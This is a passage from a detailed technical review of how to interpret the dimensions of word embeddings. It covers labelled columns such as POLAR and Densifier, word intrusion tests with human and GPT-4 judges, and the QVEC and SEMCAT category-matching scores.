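and goes on to include "wood", "atoms", "aluminum" and "greenhouse". It has 20 terms in all, which is also the average, and 11 of them are grammatical.

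Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked for intruders among five words. They were right 31% of the time for the original dense columns, 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding, and 80% for Templeton's columns. The difference between the last two was within the margin of error. Showing workers the column's name as a hint raised the figure for Templeton's columns to 84%, a small but statistically significant improvement. This is weak evidence for the names, because a hint such as "ant" beside "beetle", "insect", "bee" and "ants" is one more example of the group.

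A name can also be misleading. The top words of the column "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so the column seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone. The name is accurate because the atom is the vector of "shall", but a reader who saw only the name would probably not guess that the column represents tone.

Recall has a more basic problem. Once the program has removed the grammatical part, "nitrogen" points exactly along its own atom. Any combination of other atoms that gives the same vector has a larger sum of absolute weights, so the best code for "nitrogen" uses its own column and no column named after another word. A column named after one metal therefore can't include any other metal that has its own column. If "aluminum" and "copper" were both among the 3,000 names, for example, copper would have a zero in the aluminum column.

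Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, avoid this by forbidding a word to represent itself. With the dense word vectors as the columns of a matrix X, they look for a matrix of weights C such that

X ≈ XC, with Cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Cᵢᵢ = 0

so each word is a weighted sum of other words. Every word in the vocabulary can serve as an atom, whereas Templeton used 3,000. They also replaced the absolute-value penalty with losses based on SPINE's, because that penalty tends to pick one word from a set of near-synonyms and ignore the rest. One of Templeton's equations begins "structure = 0.91 × structures", which may be an example.

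In Xia and Zhu's table made from GloVe, 95% of the weights are zero. With SPINE's training vocabulary of 15,000 words, each word would still have 750 nonzero weights, far too many to read as an equation. Xia and Zhu used no human judges. On the automatic distance ratio, their table scored 1.27 for GloVe and 1.34 for word2vec, compared with 1.25 and 1.28 for SPINE. They argue that fixed atoms make the columns repeatable between runs. This is true of the column names, but they report no test of whether the weights are also repeatable.

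### Columns defined by opposites

In *The POLAR Framework*, Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) named each dimension after a pair of opposites, such as hot and cold. They followed Osgood's rating scales, on which people place a concept between two opposites. For each of 1,468 pairs, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's to get a direction. They then wrote each word's original vector as a weighted sum of these directions and used the weights as the word's new vector.

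With 1,468 directions and 300 numbers to match, infinitely many sets of weights would work. POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads a word over similar columns, so the table is not sparse. For example, if two pairs of opposites had the same direction, a word along it would get the weights 0.5 and 0.5 rather than 1 and 0, because their squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

The method fails when the number of pairs is close to 300, because there is then usually only one exact solution, and its weights can be very large. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the vector (0, 1) needs the weights −100 and 100. Mathew and colleagues left numbers of pairs close to 300 out of their plots.

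POLAR's evaluation tested whether a word's largest columns suit the word, rather than what a column's top words have in common. For each of 100 words, three people saw the word's five largest columns mixed with five random ones from the lower half, and chose the five that described the word best. The column chosen most often was among POLAR's five in 88% of cases, against 50% by chance. All five choices matched in 9% of cases, against 0.5% by chance. On average, the annotators agreed on only 2.4 of the five. For "unlock" they preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness, while POLAR's largest columns included foolish–intelligent and curve–square.

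Opposites work well for properties but badly for most categories. "Hot" and "cold" are both words for temperature, yet they are at opposite ends of their column, and "metal" and "vehicle" have no obvious opposites. A later version of POLAR accounts for word senses by using language models that compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so a word can have a different position on the scales for each sense.

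Densifier, presented by Rothe, Ebert and Schütze in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), uses a list of labelled words instead of a single pair of opposites. It trains a rotation that concentrates one kind of information, such as sentiment, concreteness or frequency, in a space about 100 times smaller than the original. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) replaces the gradual training with a direct formula. In its geometric explanation, the new axis runs as nearly as possible parallel to the differences between words with different labels and at right angles to the differences between words with the same label.

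Densifier can reserve separate columns for several properties with one rotation. It has the usual limits of a rotation, however, so it suits a few chosen properties better than a full list of categories.

*Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors* (2019) also builds in dimensions such as gender and sentiment, by specifying before training where certain words should lie. These dimensions became more interpretable when many words defined them and when those words could also differ in other dimensions. Even then, they did not fully isolate the concepts, and the paper suggests using several dimensions for a complex concept instead of one pair of opposites.

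### What a label chosen in advance is worth

Naming columns in advance gives every column a label, but somebody has to choose the labels. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* notes that no standard list of semantic categories exists. A different size limit would have produced a different set of groups from Roget's Thesaurus. A fixed list also excludes groupings that nobody expected, such as the component for famous people called David that ICA found.

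Information that has no column of its own can still be present in other columns. All 300 columns of the Roget table are named after thesaurus groups, yet the table scores 63.5% on grammatical analogies, against 64.1% for ordinary GloVe. The grammatical information must therefore be in columns named after other things. A label such as FOOD describes the words with the highest values in its column, but it may be a poor description of the thousands of smaller values.

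The guaranteed label also makes high values less informative. Suppose someone trains a fruit column on a list that contains cherry and plum. High values for those two words show only that the training worked, but high values for banana and mango, which were not on the list, show that the column has captured something about fruit in general. The Roget experiments include examples of unlisted words that rose, but no count of how many unlisted members of each category did so, or of how many non-members rose with them.

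Şenel and colleagues scored their Roget columns on a different list, the 110 categories, and argue that the two sources are independent. They also acknowledge that some concepts appear in both, and this overlap should raise the score for those columns. Different people compiled the lists, but both contain common English categories, so the test is only partly independent. A fairer test would first remove every word on the scoring list from the training groups.

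A column matches its label more easily when the label is chosen afterwards, as with the fruit column relabelled "sweet things to eat". If a rotation had produced a column with "warsaw" and "kraków" near the top, someone could have called it "Poland" and counted it as a success. In the Roget table the column was already named TASTE, so the same words counted as errors.

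## Do people see what a dimension's top words have in common?

Researchers can use the word intrusion test to check whether a column's top words look related to readers, whatever label the column has. People try to find the intruder, a word that doesn't belong with the others. If they find it, the other words presumably have something in common.

### From topic models to word vectors

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed the test for topic models, programs that find groups of words ("topics") in a collection of documents. They showed people the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in random order. Most people readily pick "apple" as the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

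The intruder must have a low probability in the topic under test and a high probability in some other topic. Without the second requirement, it would often be a rare word, and people could spot it for that reason alone.

A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and one unrelated word among the top words can lower it sharply. The top words of one topic were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". When people saw these words with an intruder, 87.5% chose "taxis" instead, so the topic scored low even though its other four words were clearly about politics.

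Scores were lower for words with many senses in WordNet (a correlation of −0.235), as one would expect for words like "bass". They were only slightly higher for words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy (0.109), so people can evidently see connections between words that are far apart in it.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell brought the test to word embeddings in 2012, when they introduced NNSE. In the version that later became common, people see four top words and an intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The intruder comes from the lower half of the column and must rank in the top 10% of another column. Faruqui and colleagues give this example:

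naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The intruder is "identity". The other four are the top words of a column in one of their sparse tables, and "identity" is near the top of another column in that table, with "relationships", "connections" and "relations". It is harder to say what the other four share, because "naval" and "marine" are about the sea, while "industrial" and "technological" are about industry. A reader might pick "identity" just because it is the only word that can't be an adjective, and this would count as correct even though the other four don't name members of any one category. Chang and colleagues told their participants to go by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling, which would make this item harder.

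### How sparse embeddings scored

Luo and colleagues, who built OIWE, the version of skip-gram without negative entries, compared it with NNSE and ordinary skip-gram. *Interpretable Word Embeddings*, the web page for their program, reports that people found the intruder in 92.0% of cases for NNSE and 32.6% for ordinary skip-gram. For OIWE, the figure was 61.4% with simple clipping and 94.8% with the check on step size.

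Faruqui and colleagues tested their sparse coding on four dense embeddings. They ranked the columns of each dense and sparse embedding by variance and took the top 25, which gave 100 items of each kind. Three judges answered all of them. Their average accuracy rose from 57% on the dense columns to 71% on the sparse ones, and the agreement between them rose from 70% to 77%. (The paper's text gives 57% and 71% as the agreement figures, but its table shows that they are accuracies.) Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

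Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test for SPINE, their sparse autoencoder. They drew 300 of the 1,000 columns at random from each sparse table and also tested the original GloVe and word2vec columns. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random.

| Study | Embedding | Intruder found | Columns recognised, allowing for guesses |
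|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four dense embeddings | 57% | 46% |
| | Sparse coding | 71% | 64% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 4% |
| | Sparse coding from GloVe | 28% | 10% |
| | SPINE from GloVe | 68% | 60% |
| | word2vec | 26% | 8% |
| | Sparse coding from word2vec | 42% | 27% |
| | SPINE from word2vec | 75% | 69% |

The last column gives an estimate of r, the fraction of dimensions for which people recognise what the top words have in common, assuming that they always find the intruder for those dimensions and guess for the rest. The expected score is then r + (1 − r)/5, so r = (score − 20%)/80%.

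For GloVe this gives only 4%, but the workers weren't just guessing. If three people choose at random among five words, at least two agree 52% of the time and all three agree 4% of the time. For GloVe the figures were 76% and 22%. The final answer was right for only 23% of the questions, so at least two workers must have chosen the same wrong word for more than half of them. This means that one of the column's own top words often looked odder than the intruder, as "taxis" did. For SPINE, all three workers agreed on nearly half of the questions.

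### Why the same method scored 71% and 28%

Sparse coding scored 71% in the intrusion test run by its designers, but only 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. Both studies chose intruders by the same rule, so something else must explain the difference.

One likely cause is the choice of columns. The 71% comes from the 100 columns with the highest variance, about 1.3% of the 7,460 in the four sparse tables that Faruqui and colleagues tested, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' figures come from a random sample. A column with high variance has some large values, so its top words may stand out more clearly than those of a typical column.

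Selection may also have helped the dense tables. Their 57% is far above the scores of dense columns in other studies: 23% and 26% in SPINE's test, 28% in Şenel and colleagues' test of GloVe, 31% in Templeton's test and 33% in Luo and colleagues'. Two of the dense tables in Faruqui and colleagues' test had only about 50 columns, which may have mattered too.

A less convincing explanation is that crowd workers are less careful than three judges who answer every question. The crowd workers in SPINE's test found most of the intruders in SPINE's own columns, and those in Templeton's test scored 77% on Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding.

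Templeton's result suggests that the sparse tables in SPINE's test were unusually poor. They had 1,000 columns instead of 3,000, and the other recommended settings may not suit the smaller number. Subramanian and colleagues also describe the method as non-negative, but Faruqui and colleagues ran their intrusion test on codes that could have negative entries.

However, Templeton's test also differed in other ways that could have made its questions easier. It used only lowercase words from the 20,000 most frequent, after further filtering, and it took intruders from the lower half of a column without requiring them to rank high in another column. The dense columns still scored only 31%, but easier questions don't help much if a column's top words have nothing in common. None of the three studies changed one condition at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each condition contributed.

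Differences in how SPINE and sparse coding were tuned may also matter. In *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) used a coherence measure to choose the settings for both methods. They trained GloVe and skip-gram on more than six billion words of medical papers, then used each method to recode the 20,000 most frequent words into 1,000 columns.

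There were no human scores, because it was hard to find enough people with the medical knowledge to take an intrusion test. For example, the strongest column for "insulin" in the SPINE version of GloVe has the top words "rosiglitazone, hyperinsulinemia, igf, hyperglycemia, pioglitazone". A doctor would connect all of these with diabetes, but many other readers would not.

Samadi and colleagues instead measured how well each column's top words matched groups in a medical vocabulary. With GloVe vectors as input, SPINE scored 18.1 and sparse coding 9.9, compared with 8.6 for the original vectors. With skip-gram vectors, the scores were 16.7, 12.3 and 9.6 respectively. The methods ranked in the same order in the human test, so SPINE's lead probably doesn't come only from tuning one method for coherence and the other for similarity.

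The scores for NNSE and SPINE also come from separate studies. *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?* (Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues, 2022) states that SPINE did better than both sparse coding and NNSE on the intrusion test. But Subramanian and colleagues' comparison doesn't include NNSE, and NNSE's 92% in Luo and colleagues' test is higher than either of SPINE's scores. The published scores therefore don't show whether NNSE or SPINE has more coherent columns.

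### Larger vocabularies and hesitant judges

Most of these tests covered only fairly frequent English words. Prouteau and colleagues tested SPINE and SINr on French news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. SINr makes its columns from communities in a network of words. Each question had three top words and an intruder, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They left out most names, which readers might not recognise because the articles covered two decades.

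The judges were 19 master's students in language processing. They had an hour for 99 questions each, and three or four of them answered each question. They could say that they were hesitating, that all the words belonged together or that none did. Prouteau and colleagues tested 200 columns from each of three tables:

| Answer | SPINE, 1,000 columns | SINr, 22,807 columns | SINr, 4,708 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
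| Found the intruder | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Thought all four words belonged together | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Was sure of a wrong word | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no connection between the words | 19% | 14% | 15% |

SPINE's 36% is far below the 75% in English, partly because the students didn't have to choose a single word. Suppose they had been forced to choose, and had picked at random between the words they were hesitating over, or among all four when they saw no odd one out. SPINE would then have scored about 51%, the larger SINr table 47% and the smaller one 52%. These scores are still well below 75%, even though a random guess is more likely to be right with four words than with five.

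Prouteau and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the vocabulary. Subramanian and colleagues used about 15,000 frequent words, while theirs had 323,000, so a column's top three words can be much more obscure. The French version of SPINE also kept the settings chosen for English, which may not have suited it. Agreement among the students was low (kappa 0.23), partly because they had so many possible answers.

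Prouteau and colleagues count cases where all four words seemed to belong together as a sign of coherence, which is generous because the intruder is not supposed to fit. They suggest that SINr's many columns may partly repeat each other. If so, an intruder from one column could resemble the top words of another. Chang and colleagues suspected the same problem in a topic model whose topics were correlated.

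The French questions also show that people can find the intruder when the other words share a subject but not a category. One question had the words "droit" (law), "mort" (death), "peine" (penalty) and the intruder "fortune". The first three words all relate to criminal justice, and "peine de mort" is French for the death penalty, but they are not members of one category. A column about criminal justice can therefore pass the test as easily as a column of fruits.

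Other questions depend on what the judge knows. *SEMIE* (2021), which tested embeddings for small specialised collections of text, gives the example "hyundai, crumbled, spectra, suzuki, kia", where the intruder is "crumbled". "Spectra" was a car made by Kia, but someone who knows the word only from physics could reasonably choose it. *SEMIE*'s method starts with a set of anchor terms, which the researchers removed from its tables before the test, so high scores couldn't come simply from showing people those terms.

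### Scoring coherence without people

Tests with human judges are slow and expensive. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* also objects that the test gives only a yes or no for each dimension. This is true with one judge or a majority vote, but Chang and colleagues' score is the share of people who find the intruder, which can take many values.

Automatic measures replace the judges with a similarity score for pairs of words. The coherence of dimension d is the average similarity of all pairs among its n top words:

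coh(d) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(wₚ, w_q), summed over all pairs with p < q

A common similarity measure is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Ten top words form 45 pairs, and a single unrelated word is in nine of them. That word lowers the score but doesn't necessarily ruin it, whereas "taxis" made a whole topic fail the intrusion test.

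The result depends on how similarity is measured. Pointwise mutual information gives higher scores to words that occur in the same texts, such as "penalty" and "death", than to members of a category that rarely appear together. Samadi and colleagues tuned their settings using cosine similarity in the original dense embeddings. This measure scores a dimension highly for grouping words that were already close in those embeddings, even if they were close for a bad reason.

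In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) applied the formula to sentences instead of words, using each dimension's ten highest-ranked. One of their similarity measures was the negative of the word2vec distance between two sentences' words, so scores closer to zero are better. On image captions, random pairs of sentences scored −3.12 on average, a dense embedding −3.00 and a sparse recoding of it −2.86.

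These averages are close, but the scores of individual dimensions varied much more. One dimension scored −2.32, and all its top sentences described something lying on something else, such as a cat on a suitcase. Another scored −3.12, no better than random pairs, and its top sentences included goats in a grassy area and people in lounge chairs on a beach. Trifonov and colleagues found that the score generally agreed with their own impression of the dimensions, though this is weaker evidence than a test with independent judges.

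They also applied the formula to ten sentences drawn at random from all those that activated a dimension. Unlike the intrusion test, this measures how quickly coherence falls below the top ranks. For some dimensions, they could see the same pattern in every active sentence.

### Language models as judges

Language models can also take the intrusion test. In Musil and Mareček's experiment, they scored higher on ICA dimensions than on word2vec dimensions, as people did. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 only on the ICA dimensions, where the top words had more in common.

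The counts for people and models aren't directly comparable, because a model had to be right in at least three of five attempts at each question. Under this rule, a model guessing at random on each attempt would pass about 6% of the questions, and one that always chose the same word, regardless of its position, would pass about 20%. Depending on which rate is closer to GPT-4's own when it guesses, it recognised between about 400 and 490 of the 1,024 ends of the ICA columns. The same kind of estimate for the human annotators was about 276.

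GPT-4 therefore seems to detect connections that people miss. This is useful for specialised vocabularies, such as medical ones, where suitable judges are hard to find. But a model's score then overstates how readable the columns are for an ordinary person. The agreement between people and models is also about whole tables, so both could rate ICA higher than word2vec and still disagree about which columns make sense.

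### What four words leave out

In Faruqui and colleagues' sparse GloVe table, the average column is active for roughly 9,000 words. People see only four of these words in the test, so it can't measure precision or recall. The intruder doesn't help measure either, because it comes from the lower half of the column, far from the doubtful cases in the middle.

People don't have to say what the words have in common, so a correct answer doesn't give the column a label. Someone who removes "apple" from dog, cat, horse and pig may be thinking of mammals, of animals or of farms. If the intruder were "eagle", they would have to notice that the others are mammals, and if it were "sheep", they would have little reason to choose it. The usual rule makes such close intruders unlikely, so the test gives little evidence about which level of a taxonomy a column matches.

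A word's vector can be hard to interpret even when each column is coherent. Guillot and colleagues point out that the intrusion test covers only single dimensions. Chang and colleagues used a second test for the corresponding problem in topic models. They showed people the beginning of a document and four topics, three that the model weighted highly for that document and one that it gave a low weight, and asked which topic didn't belong. For a word embedding, one could show people "cherry" with its three strongest columns and a fourth in which its value is zero. POLAR's test, in which people chose the columns that best described a word, is close to this.

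## Do dimensions match human lists of semantic categories?

A list of category members written beforehand can give a column a label, which the word intrusion test cannot. A program can also compare the list with thousands of the column's values instead of four words. But the result depends on who wrote the list and what they left out.

### QVEC: one supersense for each column

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, proposed a score called QVEC, which compares an embedding with a second table whose columns have names. They made the second table from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word. For every noun and verb that occurs at least five times in SemCor, they recorded how its uses divide among WordNet's 41 noun and verb supersenses. Here are some of the shares for three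 of the 4,199 words:

| | noun.food | noun.animal | verb.motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| duck | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| fish | 16% | 68% | 0% |

In these texts, "chicken" refers to food twice as often as it refers to the animal, and "duck" is usually a verb meaning to move to avoid being hit.

The program takes each column of the embedding and computes its correlation with each of the 41 supersense columns, over the words that both tables contain. It then matches the column to the supersense with the highest correlation. Several columns may have the same supersense, so they don't compete, and the score is the sum

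QVEC = Σᵢ maxⱼ r(xᵢ, sⱼ)

where xᵢ is column i of the embedding, sⱼ is the column for supersense j and r is the correlation. (A column that has no positive correlation adds nothing.)

Tsvetkov and colleagues scored 11 embeddings with 300 columns each. Dividing a score by 300 gives the average correlation between a column and its best supersense:

| Embedding | QVEC | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
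| GloVe, adjusted with WordNet | 42.1 | 0.14 |
| word2vec, predicting a word from its neighbours | 40.3 | 0.13 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 35.9 | 0.12 |
| GloVe | 34.4 | 0.11 |
| LSA, an older method that compresses a count table | 19.7 | 0.07 |

These correlations are low. A column of random numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.015, in either direction, with any one supersense, and its best correlation across all 41 would average about 0.03, so a random table would score about 10. GloVe's columns do better, but a correlation of 0.11 means the supersense accounts for just over 1% of the variation in a column. The top score is also partly circular, because the first table in the list had already been adjusted with WordNet, the source of the supersenses.

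In a skip-gram table with 50 columns, one column was matched to noun.body, the supersense for parts of the body, with a fairly high correlation of 0.26. Its top ten words were "amputated, sprained, palsy, semenya, lacerations, genital, cervical, concussion, congenital, abdominal". Most of these words are about injuries and medical conditions, and Semenya is a runner. The label roughly fits, but a person who saw the list would probably choose a different one.

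A column can be easy to interpret and still have a low correlation with a supersense, because supersenses are broad. Suppose that 600 of 4,000 words are artifacts and 40 of those are vehicles. A perfect vehicle column, with a 1 for every vehicle and a 0 for everything else, would have a correlation of only 0.24 with noun.artifact. Its precision for artifacts would be 100%, but its recall would be 40/600, or about 7%.

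The distribution of values in a column also limits its correlation with a category. In most GloVe columns, the values follow a bell curve. If a category makes up 1% of the words and those words are exactly the top 1% of such a column, the correlation is only about 0.27. A sparse column would therefore get a higher QVEC score than a dense one even if both had the same words at the top.

Tsvetkov and colleagues describe QVEC as favouring recall over precision, in the sense that a meaningless column does little harm to the score. But a table can score highly without covering all the supersenses. A table with 300 copies of the body column would score 78, almost twice the highest score above, with 40 supersenses missing. Tables with more columns also generally score higher, so Tsvetkov and colleagues advise using QVEC only to compare tables of the same size.

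QVEC was designed to predict how useful an embedding would be, and it does this well. Across 21 embedding tables with 300 columns each, QVEC scores had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Scores on the word-similarity test MEN had a correlation of only 0.55 with the same accuracy. QVEC's correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for detecting metaphors and 0.74 for classifying newsgroup posts. But the classifiers in these tasks could combine all 300 columns, so a table could do well on them without having a single readable column.

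### Why QVEC-CCA no longer tests coordinates

Rotation can lower QVEC, as the fruit and vehicle table from the discussion of Zobnin's theorem shows. In that table, cherry and plum are (1, 0), and car and truck are (0, 1). If the named table has a column for food and one for artifacts, each embedding column has a correlation of 1 with one of them, so QVEC is 2. After the 45-degree rotation, the first column still separates the two groups perfectly, but the second has the same value for all four words and adds nothing, so QVEC falls to 1.

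This sensitivity to rotation is what a test of single coordinates needs. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, regarded it as a weakness, because they wanted to measure the quality of the whole table and the axes of an ordinary embedding are arbitrary. Their replacement, QVEC-CCA, uses canonical correlation analysis. With X for the embedding and S for the supersense table, both with one row per word, it computes

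QVEC-CCA = max r(Xv, Sw)

where the program may choose any weights v for the columns of the embedding and any weights w for the supersenses. It looks for one mixture of columns and one mixture of supersenses that agree as closely as possible.

If we replace X with XR, where R is any invertible matrix, the program can replace v with R⁻¹v and get the same mixture as before, since XRR⁻¹v = Xv. The score therefore stays the same under rotation and every other invertible linear transformation. For a 300-column embedding, these transformations have 90,000 degrees of freedom, all of which leave the training fit unchanged. GloVe, its Varimax rotation and its ICA version would all get the same score, even though their columns differ greatly in readability. For the small table, QVEC-CCA is 1 before and after the rotation.

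The new score predicted performance about as well as QVEC. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 on film reviews, against 0.88 for QVEC, 0.77 against 0.74 on newsgroup posts, and 0.73 against 0.75 on metaphors. If QVEC had been measuring something special about the axes, dropping them should have changed these results more. For dense tables with arbitrary axes, QVEC probably gives a rough estimate of how much information the whole table contains about supersenses.

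Tsvetkov and colleagues also wanted scores to be comparable between tables of different sizes. A QVEC-CCA score never exceeds 1, but adding columns can raise it and can never lower it, because the method can give the new columns a weight of zero. On 4,199 words, a table of random numbers would score about 0.36 with 300 columns and about 0.57 with 1,000. A comparison between a dense table and an overcomplete one would therefore favour the overcomplete one.

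### HyperLex: categories with two words

Jang and Myaeng (2017) tested whether individual columns of NNSE, the non-negative sparse embedding from 2012, represent semantic categories. According to *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, they took their categories from HyperLex, a dataset about which words name kinds of other things. They counted a column as representing a category if the average value of the category's words in that column was above a threshold.

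HyperLex yields 1,399 categories, far more than WordNet has supersenses, all based on the relation "is a kind of". But it contains only 1,752 different words, and the average category has about two. With so few words, one value can decide the result: values of 0.8 and 0 have the same average as 0.4 and 0.4, though only the second pair suggests that the column covers both words. Two words are also too few to show whether the column covers the rest of the category.

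Averaging a category's values in a column also works much better for NNSE than for a dense table, where an ordinary word doesn't have a value of zero. In one GloVe table, only column 57 of the two columns compared distinguishes words for jobs from other words. Job words averaged 0.44 in that column, compared with −0.05 for all words. In column 221, job words averaged 0.38 and all words averaged 0.37.

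### SEMCAT: 110 categories from teaching lists

Şenel and colleagues made SEMCAT, a list with much larger categories, for *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. They started with 168 word lists from a website for teachers. They removed lists whose words shared only a grammatical property, such as being adverbs, and very specific lists, such as good luck symbols. They also removed any word that wasn't among the 50,000 most frequent in Wikipedia. SEMCAT has 110 categories and 6,559 different words. The average category has 91 words, but sizes vary widely.

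SEMCAT's categories include several kinds of relation by design. The category "sciences" contains astronomy, botany and economics, which are all sciences. "Cooking" contains "bake", "dough", "grill" and "oil", which belong together only because people use them in a kitchen. A column can therefore match a SEMCAT category without matching a category in WordNet's sense.

To measure how strongly a column represents a category, they compared two distributions: the column's values for the category's words and its values for all other words. If the column has nothing to do with the category, the two should be alike. The measure is the Bhattacharyya distance for bell curves:

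W = ¼ ln( ¼ (σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2) ) + ¼ (μₚ − μ_q)² / (σₚ² + σ_q²)

Here μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation for the category's words, and μ_q and σ_q are those for the other words. The first part is 0 if the two groups are equally spread out and grows as their spreads diverge. The second part grows with the distance between the two means. In a statistical test, 255 of GloVe's 300 columns were consistent with a bell curve, and the other 45 were close to a bell curve.

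The formula's weight measures how much one could learn about a category from a column, not what the column's top words have in common. It can therefore be high for a column that no reader would connect with the category. Words for cars had a mean of −0.08 in column 133, almost the same as the general mean of −0.04, but their standard deviation was 0.15, compared with 0.35 for all words. These numbers give a weight of about 0.16, of which only 0.003 comes from the difference in means. That weight is substantial, since the highest for any category and column was 0.63. But the car words are bunched in the middle of the column, so a reader who looked at either end would find few of them.

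### Columns with one category, three or many

The 300 columns differ in how their weights are spread across the 110 categories. Column 2 has a high weight for only one category, the sciences. Column 45 has high weights for housing, rooms and the sciences. Column 6 has low weights for many categories, and none stands out. Column 2 is the clearest match of the three, but even that match isn't exclusive, because column 45 also carries information about the sciences.

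A few columns held most of the information about mathematics, while information about animals and tools was spread over many. Metals had the highest total weight across all columns, because the list is fairly short and its words have similar vectors. The category "pirate" had the lowest, since its words are scattered across the embedding. A second GloVe table, trained with a different random seed, had similar totals and similar numbers of strong columns for each category.

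The weights can also turn GloVe into a table with named columns. The group gave each weight a minus sign if the category's words were below average in that column, and scaled the weights so that each category's absolute weights summed to 1. Multiplying GloVe's standardised columns by these weights gave each word a value for each of the 110 categories. "Soldier" got high values for jobs, people, weapons and pirates, although it was on none of those lists.

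A fairer test computed the weights from 60% of each category's words and checked whether the other 40% ranked near the top of the new column. Using only the 25 largest weights for each category, the program found more of these unseen words than a simpler method based on the category's average vector, however many weights that method used. GloVe therefore contains directions that match these human categories and extend to words not used to compute the weights. But recovering these directions took a combination of columns, which is consistent with the weak matches for single columns.

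### Turning matches into a score

The same group also proposed an interpretability score, intended as a cheap replacement for the word intrusion test. For a category with n words, the program takes the top λ × n words of a column and counts how many belong to the category. It divides this count by n:

score = (category words among the column's top λn words) / n × 100

For example, if a category has 50 words and λ is 5, the program checks the column's top 250 words. If 20 of the category's 50 words are among them, the score is 40%. The program does the same with the column's bottom 250 words, repeats this for all 110 categories and keeps the highest result as the column's score. The embedding's score is the average over all columns.

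This score is recall with a cut-off, and it is lenient about precision. In the example, 230 of the column's top 250 words are outside the category, so its precision is 8%. Even a column that scores 100% could have 200 unrelated words in its top 250. With λ = 1, only the top 50 words would count, and precision and recall would be equal. The group preferred λ = 5, comparing it to tests in which an answer is correct if it is among a program's first five guesses.

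*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* reports these averages for λ = 5:

| Vectors | Score |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 12.0 |
| GloVe, projected onto the average vector of each category | 51.5 |
| GloVe, projected with the Bhattacharyya weights | 71.3 |

Random numbers usually score above 1 because the score keeps the best of 220 results, from 110 categories and the two ends of the dimension. For a single result in a category of average size, the program looks at 455 of 50,000 words, so it should find about 0.9% of the category by luck. In a category of 20 words, one lucky word among the top 100 adds 5%, and this happens about 4% of the time. In a category of 50 words, two lucky words add 4%, and this happens nearly 3% of the time. With 220 attempts, at least one category nearly always gets a lucky result like these.

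GloVe's score of 12.0 is thus about 7 points above chance. For a category of average size, 12% would mean that 11 of its 91 words are among a column's top 455. So GloVe's columns match human category lists barely better than random columns do. This is consistent with QVEC, where the average match was better than chance but very weak.

The score of 71.3 is partly circular, because the group built the columns from the same SEMCAT words it used to score them. When the group scored all 110 columns against only 30 randomly chosen categories, the average fell to 38.9. If the 30 columns whose own category was still on the list kept an average of about 71, the other 80 must have averaged about 27. That is still well above GloVe's 8.4 in the same test, probably because SEMCAT has related categories, such as housing and rooms. But it is much closer than 71.3 to the score one would expect against an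 independent list.

### The sparse methods on one scale

Şenel and colleagues later changed the score so that a column could match part of a category. They did this for their work with Roget's Thesaurus, published in its final form in June 2020. The program tries every n from 5 up to the size of the category, counts the category's words among the column's top 5n words, divides by n and keeps the best result. If five metals are among a column's top 25 words, the column scores 100%, even if the category has 60 words and the other 55 rank far lower. Under the old rule, the same column would score about 8%. As printed, the formula would give 200% for ten metals in the top 25, so the program presumably caps the score at 100%. Scores under the new rule aren't comparable with the 12.0 and 71.3 above.

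The 2020 comparison covers GloVe, word2vec, OIWE, sparse coding, SPINE, Word2Sense and the Roget-trained table. Word2Sense is a sparse embedding whose columns come from a topic model. Şenel and colleagues plotted these scores as curves and found that the Roget-trained table was far ahead of all the others. In their later paper on BiImp, which gives each end of a column its own word group, Şenel and colleagues printed numbers for most of these methods and added Parsimax rotation and POLAR. They left out SPINE because it had worked poorly with large vocabularies in their experiments. The last column of this table gives accuracy on analogies about meaning:

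| Embedding | Columns | Score, top end | Score, bottom end | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 79.9% |
| Sparse coding | 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 52.6% |
| Parsimax rotation | 300 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 79.6% |
| POLAR | 500 | 23.9 | 20.8 | 70.5% |
| POLAR, larger version | 1,465 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 60.0% |
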